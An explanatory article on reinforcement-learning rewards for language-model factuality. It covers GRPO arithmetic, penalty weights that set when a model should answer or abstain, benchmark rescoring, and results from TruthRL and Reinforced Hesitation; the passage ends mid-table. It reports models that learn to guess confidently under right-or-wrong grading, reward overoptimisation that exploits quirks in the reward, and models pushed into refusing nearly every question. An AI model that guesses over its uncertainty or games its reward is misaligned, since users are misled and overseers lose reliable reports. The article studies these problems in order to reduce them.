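# Rewards that credit correct statements and penalise wrong ones in training language models for factuality

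## What a factuality reward is and how it changes a model

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations, such as an invented date of birth or the title of a book that nobody wrote. One way to reduce them is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A factuality reward is a score that depends on whether the response is true. The simplest signed form adds points for a correct statement and subtracts them for a wrong one. It often has a separate value for abstention, which is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

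Before training with a factuality reward, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which leaves gaps in its knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors follow even when the text contains no mistakes, because some facts fit no pattern and appear too seldom to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model after this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A reward does little to fill such gaps, since it only scores answers the model already produces, but it can change how the model responds when it lacks the fact.

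### One question through a training step

*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" The right answer is Paris. Suppose the model responds to the question four times, with "Paris", "I don't know", "New York" and "Boston". The responses differ because the model draws each word at random according to a set of probabilities, and training works by shifting those probabilities.

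A checker then labels each response. For short questions, the checker is usually a program or a second model that compares the response with a stored reference answer. Here it labels the first response correct, the second an abstention and the other two wrong.

Next, a formula converts labels into rewards, commonly 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty weight. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets λ to 1, which gives rewards of 1, 0, −1 and −1 in this example.

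The training algorithm in much of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a model that solves mathematics problems. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the responses to one question with each other. The result of the comparison is each response's advantage:

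Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, mean(r) is the average reward in the group, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. In the example, the mean is (1 + 0 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25. Subtracting it from each reward leaves 1.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −0.75. The squares of these numbers average 0.6875, so the standard deviation is about 0.83. Dividing by it gives "Paris" an advantage of +1.51, "I don't know" +0.30, and each wrong answer −0.90.

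Implementations differ in small ways. Some divide by one less than the group size when computing the standard deviation, which would shrink the four advantages to +1.31, +0.26, −0.78 and −0.78. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on GRPO's loss function, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are identical. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, do not divide by the standard deviation, which affects how much the penalty weight matters in training. In practice, groups are much larger than four. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs far more samples than PPO because it computes advantages only by comparing responses within a group.

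A positive advantage means that a response scored above its group's average. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in that response more likely after that question. A negative advantage has the opposite effect. In the example, "Paris" gets a strong push upwards, "I don't know" a weak one, and the two wrong cities a push downwards. When several updates reuse the same samples, GRPO also limits how much each token's probability is pushed. Once the probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, changing it further does not increase the objective that training maximises.

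This procedure never measures q, the model's probability of being right. Each step uses only four labels, but over thousands of questions the random variation in those labels averages out, and training reinforces whichever behaviour gets the higher average reward. All questions share the same weights, so a step on one question also shifts the responses to similar questions. A model can therefore learn to abstain on questions that were never in its training set.

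### The KL penalty

Training on reward alone can pull a model a long way from its original behaviour. Tian and colleagues describe the danger as overoptimisation, in which the model scores highly by exploiting quirks of the reward that have little to do with what the designers wanted. The usual guard is the KL penalty. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it compares the model in training with a fixed reference copy, usually its starting version. Training then maximises, roughly,

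average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

where β sets the price of moving away. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence for each token as ρ − ln ρ − 1, with ρ standing for the reference model's probability of the token divided by the current model's. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, then ρ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. If nothing has changed, it is zero. At the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the doubled token costs less than 0.01, which is small beside advantages of around 1.

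PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward. GRPO puts it in the loss, the overall quantity that training minimises, so the advantages in the Yo-Yo Ma example depend only on the factuality labels. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* that the penalty also keeps responses varied and stops the model from settling on a single high-scoring answer. That matters for factuality because "I don't know" fits every question, and the model can settle on it when wrong answers lose many points. The penalty is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a training recipe for mathematical reasoning with software tools, omits it.

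### Why counting only correct answers teaches guessing

Now suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. A student who is unsure should always write something. An answer with probability q of being correct earns q points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever q is above zero. Even a birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which gives it an expected reward of about 0.003 points.

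*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, proves this for any set of beliefs about the answer. Some response must be correct, and the number of plausible responses is finite, so at least one of them has a chance above zero of being correct, while abstention has none. The proof assumes only that the test-taker wants the highest expected score and knows how the grading works.

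On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it abstains. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

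Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, which influence training indirectly because developers choose data and methods to improve their scores. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, so it influences training directly. The table shows the advantage that the GRPO formula assigns to an "I don't know" response when it is the only abstention in a group of four responses.

| Other three responses | Abstention's advantage, only correct answers count | Abstention's advantage, wrong answers cost 1 |
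|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 3 wrong | 0 | +1.73 |

When only correct answers count, the advantage of abstaining is never above zero. A single correct answer in the group makes "I don't know" less likely. If the other three responses are all wrong, all four rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal, even though the model should have abstained. With a penalty for errors, the advantage of abstaining can be positive or negative, depending on how well the other responses did.

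Changing the scale of a reward that treats abstentions as errors does not help. Wei and colleagues tested a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, including abstentions. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are identical to those from a reward of 1 and 0. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with this reward and tested it on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, without access to documents. With prompting alone, the model was right on 40.1% of questions, wrong on 44.5%, and abstained on the rest. After training, it was right on 42.8% and wrong on 57.2%, and no longer abstained. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points, which would look like progress to a developer who measured only accuracy, but errors rose by 12.7 points.

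There are two simple remedies:

- Subtract points for a wrong answer, so that a guess can lose.
- Give abstention a positive value of its own, so that a guess has something to beat.

In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) recommends giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and a negative score for an error. Kalai and colleagues show that penalising errors and giving partial credit for abstaining create the same incentives if the values match. For example, deducting 3 points for an error is equivalent to giving 75% credit for abstaining. In both cases, the size of the penalty or credit determines how sure the model must be before answering raises its expected score.

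### Other meanings of "contrastive reward"

The word "contrastive" can describe a reward that sets correct statements against wrong ones, but related papers use it differently. Shen and colleagues define a contrastive reward as a response's reward minus the average reward of baseline responses, which they sample from the starting model before reinforcement learning begins. This resembles the subtraction in GRPO, except that the baseline comes from the starting model. The underlying reward need not measure truth. *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (Chern, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranks several candidate summaries of a document by an automatic factuality score. Its loss penalises the model unless it gives a better summary a sufficiently higher likelihood than a worse one. Neither method assigns points to correct, wrong and abstaining answers.

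### From ranked pairs to online training

Early work on long answers also relied on rankings. Tian and colleagues automated the fact-checking because doing it by hand was too slow. They cite a report that professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for one short biography, and that labelling 505 biographies cost about $2,000. For each of several hundred well-known people, they sampled ten biographies from a language model and used an automatic checker to estimate the fraction of statements in each that Wikipedia supported. In every pair of biographies of the same person, they marked the one with the higher fraction as preferred. They then trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and needs no new responses during training. The rate of factual errors was 53% lower on biographies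 and 50% lower on medical questions than with Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat model of the same size.

A ranked pair records which response is better but not by how much, so any points used to rank the responses are left out of training. Chen and colleagues also note that the more factual of two responses tends to be shorter, because it leaves out doubtful statements, so a model trained with DPO can learn to give much shorter answers. They therefore kept only pairs in which the two responses differed in length by no more than about 10%.

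From 2025 researchers increasingly used online reinforcement learning, in which the checker scores fresh responses from the current model at every step. They did so partly because some reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, hallucinated more than comparable models. On six benchmarks of long answers, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than Qwen-2.5-32B's. They suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had neglected factuality, though the comparison does not isolate that cause.

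*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) responded by adding a second reward to the usual one for a correct final answer, based on whether evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning. The checker that Chen and colleagues adopted for long answers originally took about two minutes per response, far too slow for a training loop that scores thousands of responses. They cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. In October 2025, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) described a stricter reward, which is 1 if the entire response is factually correct and 0 otherwise, so one false claim is penalised as much as ten. This reward reduced the hallucination rates of Qwen3 models by 39.3% on open-ended writing.

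## How the size of the penalty sets when a model should answer

Once wrong answers lose points, answering is a bet, and the penalty weight λ sets the odds. With the rewards 1, 0 and −λ, an answer that has probability q of being right earns on average

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering has the higher expected reward when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for language models that can abstain. The table shows the threshold for four penalties and the average reward for answering when the model has a 78% chance of being right.

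| Penalty weight λ | Answering threshold t | Expected reward of answering at q = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.56 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.10 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.20 |

The model should answer this question when λ is 1 or 3, and abstain when it is 4 or 9. The value of λ is also the number of correct answers needed to make up for one error. When λ is 9, nine correct answers and one wrong one add up to zero, so the model breaks even at nine correct out of ten, which is the 90% in the last row.

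A designer who starts with a required confidence can turn the formula around:

λ = t / (1 − t)

The penalty climbs steeply as t approaches 1. A threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9, 95% needs 19, and 99% needs 99.

### Chow's rule and exams with negative marking

The rule is much older than language models. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that AI benchmarks should score abstention separately, and credits the threshold to C. K. Chow. Chow's 1970 paper dealt with pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Rejecting more inputs reduces errors but also leaves fewer inputs classified. The threshold gives the best trade-off once each outcome is assigned a numerical value.

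The same arithmetic applies to exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. Suppose a multiple-choice exam has five options per question, and gives one mark for a correct answer and deducts a quarter of a mark for a wrong one. Here λ is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A blind guess also has a 20% chance of being right, so it gains nothing on average. A student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of guessing correctly from the remaining four, which is above the threshold, so they should guess.

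Such a small penalty would do little for a language model answering open questions. A made-up date or name is almost never right by luck, so there is little reward from lucky guesses to cancel. The usual aim is to stop the model from giving uncertain answers. If it should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, the penalty must be at least 1.

### Different rewards with the same threshold

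Designers choose different numbers for the three rewards, and many of these choices are equivalent. Write C for the reward for a correct answer, A for abstaining and W for a wrong answer. Answering has the higher expected reward when qC + (1 − q)W is greater than A, which rearranges to

q > (A − W) / (C − W)

Adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves both differences unchanged. Multiplying all three by a positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the number cancels. Neither change affects what an ideal model should do. (A negative multiplier would make errors the best outcome.)

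The training method KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives the standard form of 1, 0 and −2, so λ is 2 and the threshold is 2/3. The effective penalty is 2 rather than 1 because a model that answers wrongly also misses the +1 for abstaining.

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention some amount a, the general formula becomes

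t = (a + λ) / (1 + λ)

Giving half a point for abstaining and a penalty of 1 for errors sets the threshold at 0.75, the same as giving no credit for abstaining and a penalty of 3. If abstaining earns a full point, the threshold is 1 and the model never gains by answering. If abstaining is penalised as much as an error (a = −λ), the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. The +1 and −1 reward that Wei and colleagues tested has a threshold of 0 because it scores both abstentions and errors at −1.

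Ravikumar points out that the three rewards affect an ideal model's decisions only through the threshold they set, provided a correct answer earns more than an abstention and an abstention earns at least as much as an error. Designers can therefore pick any rewards with the same threshold to suit the training algorithm. He and colleagues gradually move towards rewards multiplied by 1 − t, which gives 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for an error. At a threshold of 0.9, this shrinks the penalty from 9 to 0.9 and the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.1. The ideal decision stays the same, but the smaller rewards produce smaller and steadier updates in their training method.

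### Setting the penalty from the cost of errors

The right λ depends on how much worse an error is than a missing answer. Suppose a mechanic asks a model how tightly to fasten a bolt. If the model abstains, the mechanic spends 5 minutes finding the value in a manual. If the model gives a wrong value, the mechanic loses 60 minutes redoing the job. Counting a correct answer as costing nothing, the rewards in minutes are 0, −5 and −60. Adding 5 to each gives 5, 0 and −55, and dividing by 5 gives 1, 0 and −11. So λ is 11, and the model should answer only if it is at least 92% sure. In general,

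λ = (cost of an error − cost of a missed answer) / cost of a missed answer

with both costs measured against a correct answer. The plain ratio of the two costs, 60/5 = 12, is slightly too high. Abstaining already costs the mechanic 5 minutes, so an error adds only 55.

If a wrong answer does no more harm than a missing one, λ is 0 and the model should guess. This can be nearly true of a suggestion that the user can check at a glance. Ravikumar notes that how much a wrong answer matters differs between creative writing, medical questions and legal advice, so no single threshold suits them all. A model trained with one fixed λ applies the same threshold everywhere, which is a reason to train models to follow a threshold stated in the prompt.

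### Accuracy among the answered questions

An ideal model answers only when q is above t. Its expected accuracy on the questions it answers is the average of q over those questions, so it is also above t. He and colleagues use this argument to connect the penalty with the accuracy that a user sees. For example, the model's chances of being right on four questions might be 0.95, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.3.

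| Penalty weight λ | Questions answered | Coverage | Expected accuracy among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 9 | 1 | 25% | 95% |

Accuracy is above the threshold in every row, often by a wide margin, because t is the minimum for each answer and most answers are well above it. A designer who wants 90% accuracy overall may therefore need a penalty well below 9. In this example a penalty of 3 is enough, and raising it to 9 makes the model withhold an answer that had an 85% chance of being right.

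All of this assumes that the model's estimate of q is accurate. Suppose λ is 3 and the model acts as if q were 0.9 when it is really 0.6. It will answer, lose 0.6 points on average, and be right on only 60% of such questions, below the 75% threshold. A model that underestimates q will withhold some answers that would have earned points on average.

The argument also assumes that the model maximises expected reward. He and colleagues caution that the accuracy floor describes ideal behaviour and is not guaranteed for a trained model, which may violate both assumptions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, agree that the rule is optimal for a rational agent, but prove that under certain conditions training with it can push a model towards refusing everything.

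Errors in the answer key also affect when a model should answer, because the reward depends on whether the checker accepts the answer. Ravikumar cites an audit that put the error rate in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, at 6.49%. Suppose that every such error made the true answer count as wrong, and that the model could not detect which questions had errors. Even a model whose answers were all true would have only a 93.5% chance of earning the point on each question. With any λ above about 14, its best policy would be to abstain on the whole test.

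### The same rule as a test score

Benchmarks can use the same three values to score finished models. The models' behaviour is already fixed, so λ determines which behaviour ranks higher. Ravikumar rescored eight models from 2024 using their published SimpleQA results, with each score equal to the percentage correct minus λ times the percentage wrong. The table shows four of them and a hypothetical model that always abstains.

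| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy of the eight models but came sixth at λ = 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. At λ = 2, the two Claude 3 models in the table took the top two places and o1-preview dropped from first to fifth. Abstaining on every question would have scored zero and beaten all eight models at both penalties. A model scores above zero only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is higher than the threshold t, which is 50% at λ = 1 and 67% at λ = 2. The highest accuracy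 on attempted questions was o1-preview's 47%.

The testing company Artificial Analysis has built a benchmark around λ = 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A separate model then grades each response. The score is

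100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Partially correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The score runs from −100 to 100, and the implied answering threshold is 50%.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 31% wrong. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% correctly but made so many errors that its score works out at roughly −10.

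A negative score means that a model gave more wrong answers than correct ones and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. An ideal model answers only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, so its score would not fall below zero on average. A clearly negative score is therefore evidence that the model answers many questions it is more likely to get wrong. The score alone doesn't show whether the model overestimates its knowledge or has learned to guess regardless of its chances.

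A negative score does not show that a model knows little, since GPT-5 scored below zero while sharing the highest accuracy at launch. It is also a poor guide to how often the model errs in everyday use, because Jackson and colleagues selected questions that leading models found hard. A positive score does not prove good judgement about when to answer, because a model that attempts every question and gets 60% right still scores 20.

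A score of zero is also ambiguous, because it can come from a model that is right and wrong equally often or from one that abstains on every question. A model that always abstained would have placed fourth at launch, but in practice even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, so that a model answering everything with 50% accuracy would score 25 instead of 0. That change would also lower the answering threshold to one third, and the benchmark would reward some answers that are more likely wrong than right.

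Scores have risen sharply since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. On average, models score 2 points lower on it than on the first version. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the benchmark has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers them once. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the release with 48, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now leads the company's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

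Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, at 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong, so it gives a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and for Gemini 4 Carbon it is 11%. Together with its score of 54, that rate implies that Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. It scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 despite giving fewer correct answers because it abstains far more often. Claude Fable 5.1 would be ahead if there were no penalty, but if the penalty for an error were 3 points instead of 1, it would score close to zero and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

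Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, counts accuracy and hallucination separately, with weights of 10% and 5%. No single λ describes that combination, because the hallucination part divides errors by the number of questions a model did not answer correctly. One more error therefore lowers the score of a model with 68% accuracy about 2.6 times as much as that of a model with 16%.

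## Three-outcome rewards for short answers and their measured results

TruthRL gives the clearest comparison between a reward that treats abstentions as errors and one that does not. Wei and colleagues trained the same models with both. The two-outcome reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-outcome reward is the same except that it gives 0 for an abstention.

Suppose GRPO samples two responses to a question, an abstention and a wrong answer. With the two-outcome reward, both earn −1, so the model learns nothing from the question. With the three-outcome reward, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, which makes abstaining more likely.

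A group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers therefore always pushes the model towards abstaining. Wei and colleagues expect a group with at least one correct answer to push it away from abstaining. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B, the share of abstentions did rise in groups without a correct answer and fall in groups with one.

An abstention's advantage is negative only when its group contains more correct answers than wrong ones, so one correct answer is not always enough to reverse the push towards abstaining. This matches the 50% threshold set by a penalty of 1.

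### What TruthRL gained and what it cost

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from CRAG. They tested the models on CRAG and on three datasets not used in training: NaturalQuestions, which mostly asks for single facts, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. They ran the experiment with and without retrieval, which gives the model documents from a search along with the question. The prompt always allowed "I don't know". A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared the answers with reference answers.

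The best results came with retrieval. On CRAG, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% with prompting alone to 19.4% after three-outcome training, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Compared with the two-outcome reward, which produced 60.3% correct and 39.5% wrong answers, giving abstention its own reward value lowered correct answers by 3.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 20.1.

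When the model answers from memory, without documents, most of the improvement comes from abstaining. Averaged over the four question sets, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. It abstained on more than two thirds of the questions. The table shows the averages for both models, with the percentage correct before the percentage wrong.

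| Model and setting | Prompting only | Two-outcome reward | Three-outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Llama, no retrieval | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen, retrieval | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama, retrieval | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

Wei and colleagues also compared TruthRL with supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers. After ordinary supervised training on the reference answers, Llama with retrieval got 49.3% of CRAG questions wrong, more than it did with prompting. R-Tuning replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" when the model cannot answer the question. They counted a question as one the model could not answer if none of 256 sampled responses was correct. With R-Tuning, Llama got 33.1% of the questions wrong and 48.4% right.

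Methods that learn from preferences between responses did better than ordinary supervised training but worse than TruthRL. After one round of DPO, 43.7% of answers were wrong. Repeating it with fresh responses lowered this to 29.5% after the third round, but a fourth round raised it to 33.9%.

Without retrieval, Qwen made slightly fewer errors on average when trained with R-Tuning than with TruthRL (11.3% against 12.9%), but it also gave only about half as many correct answers. On MuSiQue, both models trained with TruthRL gave more wrong answers than correct ones, with and without retrieval, so they would have scored higher under TruthRL's own reward by abstaining on every question.

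Other tests suggest that the models learned more than a general reluctance to answer. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama trained with the three-outcome reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the two-outcome model was wrong nearly every time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unlike the training questions, the three-outcome model abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% before training. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

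The gains were smaller for stronger models. Three-outcome training cut the error rate of Llama 3.3 70B on CRAG with retrieval from 26.4% to 17.3%, while accuracy stayed at about 58%.

### Judging a model by its training reward

Wei and colleagues rank the methods by a truthfulness score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. This is the average three-outcome reward multiplied by 100, so they judge TruthRL by the quantity it was trained to maximise, while most of the other methods had different objectives. A high score shows that the training carried over to new questions, but not that a penalty of 1 suits every use.

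Their own test of different abstention rewards illustrates the problem. They trained three versions of Llama, with −0.5, 0 or +0.5 points for abstaining, and kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1. The last column below shows the scores of the same three models when each abstention earns half a point.

| Training reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, abstention worth 0 | Score, abstention worth 0.5 |
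|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, and it does give the highest result on their score. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a half-point reward for abstaining scores highest instead.

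The advantage over the two-outcome reward depends much less on the scoring. In the four averages above, changing from the two-outcome to the three-outcome reward reduced correct answers by 6 to 10 points and wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. The three-outcome models would score higher at any penalty above about 0.3, so a designer would prefer the two-outcome reward only if they considered errors nearly harmless.

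The size of that advantage varies with the model and the training questions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran both rewards on NaturalQuestions without retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B gave 56.3% correct and 43.7% wrong answers with the two-outcome reward, and 34.9% correct and 11.5% wrong answers with the three-outcome reward. The break-even penalty here is about 0.7.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used the same rewards of +1, 0 and −1 on multiple-choice medical questions. Qwen3-4B answered 55.7% correctly and abstained on 16%, while the smaller Granite-3.3-2B answered only 15% correctly and abstained on 78%. The test used only about 100 questions, but the difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance. Che and colleagues' theory predicts near-total refusal under some conditions, but they consider TruthRL's success compatible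 with that theory.

By contrast, Granite never learned to abstain when Jha and colleagues trained it on open-ended mathematics problems with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. The model had almost never written "I don't know" before training, and GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model samples during training.

### Labels for unknown questions and grades for reasoning

Wei and colleagues tried to improve TruthRL by changing the reward for questions the model could not answer. They reused the 256 sampled responses and labelled a question as unknown if none was correct. For unknown questions, they gave +1 for abstaining and −1 for any other response.

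This helped the two-outcome reward, which otherwise never favours abstention. Llama's average truthfulness score with retrieval rose from 4.5 to 11.7 under the two-outcome reward but fell from 25.6 to 23.2 under the three-outcome reward. Wei and colleagues attribute the fall to the labels, which they set before training and did not update as the model changed.

The way GRPO computes advantages may explain why the labels added so little. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, whether their rewards are +1 and −1 or 0 and −1. The labels matter mainly when the model correctly answers a question labelled unknown, and then they do harm, because the correct answer earns −1.

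A second set of variants graded the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. A judge model gave the reasoning 1 if it supplied precise, relevant information and 0 if not. Wei and colleagues combined this grade with the three-outcome reward in three ways:

- **Multiplying:** the reward is the outcome reward times (1 + grade). A correct answer with good reasoning earns 2, but a wrong answer with good reasoning loses 2 instead of 1.
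- **Adding:** good reasoning earns an extra half point whatever the outcome.
- **Conditional:** a correct answer earns 1 only if the reasoning is good, and otherwise 0, the same as an abstention.

None of the three methods of including the reasoning grade in the reward improved truthfulness on CRAG. The score was 37.2 without the grade, and 37.0, 36.1 and 35.6 with it. Rewarding only the outcome had already raised the share of responses with good reasoning from 50.2% to 56.6%. Adding the grade to the outcome reward raised that share further, to 59.1%, while the other two methods lowered it slightly.

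The choice of checker mattered far more. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that checks answers during training with a simple rule-based program, the trained model abstained on nearly every question, so it was wrong on 3.6% and right on almost none. A checker that rejects correct answers because of their wording penalises the model for them, which makes answering riskier than it should be.

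### Reinforced Hesitation: a separate model for each penalty

TruthRL produces a model with one built-in threshold. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the TruthRL reward and then varied the confidence level requested in the prompt, the model's abstention rate hardly changed. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) instead train a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The rewards are 1, 0 and −λ, with λ from 0 to as high as 20. They use Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

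The first experiment tested whether instructions alone would make models abstain. It told 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions. Some models did respond to the penalties on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100.

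The first training experiment used logic puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model had to work out who was who from what the inhabitants said. With no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1 or 2, it answered 70% to 85% of them and was right on 95% to 99% of those. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

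The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly ended up the same way. About 80 steps into training, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the hard ones.

A model can abstain on a puzzle for reasons other than lacking a fact. Mohamadi and colleagues capped each response at 4,096 tokens, and before training, about 90% of attempts at hard puzzles reached that limit. Of the 44 abstentions whose wording they examined, 59% cited time or effort, for example that the puzzle was taking too long.

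They therefore ran two more experiments, one with Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark and one with Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The MedMCQA experiment is the closest to factuality training because its questions depend mostly on knowledge.

| Penalty weight λ | Answering threshold | MATH: coverage | MATH: accuracy when answering | Medical: coverage | Medical: accuracy when answering |
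|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 65.6% | 95.8% | 0.4% | not reported |

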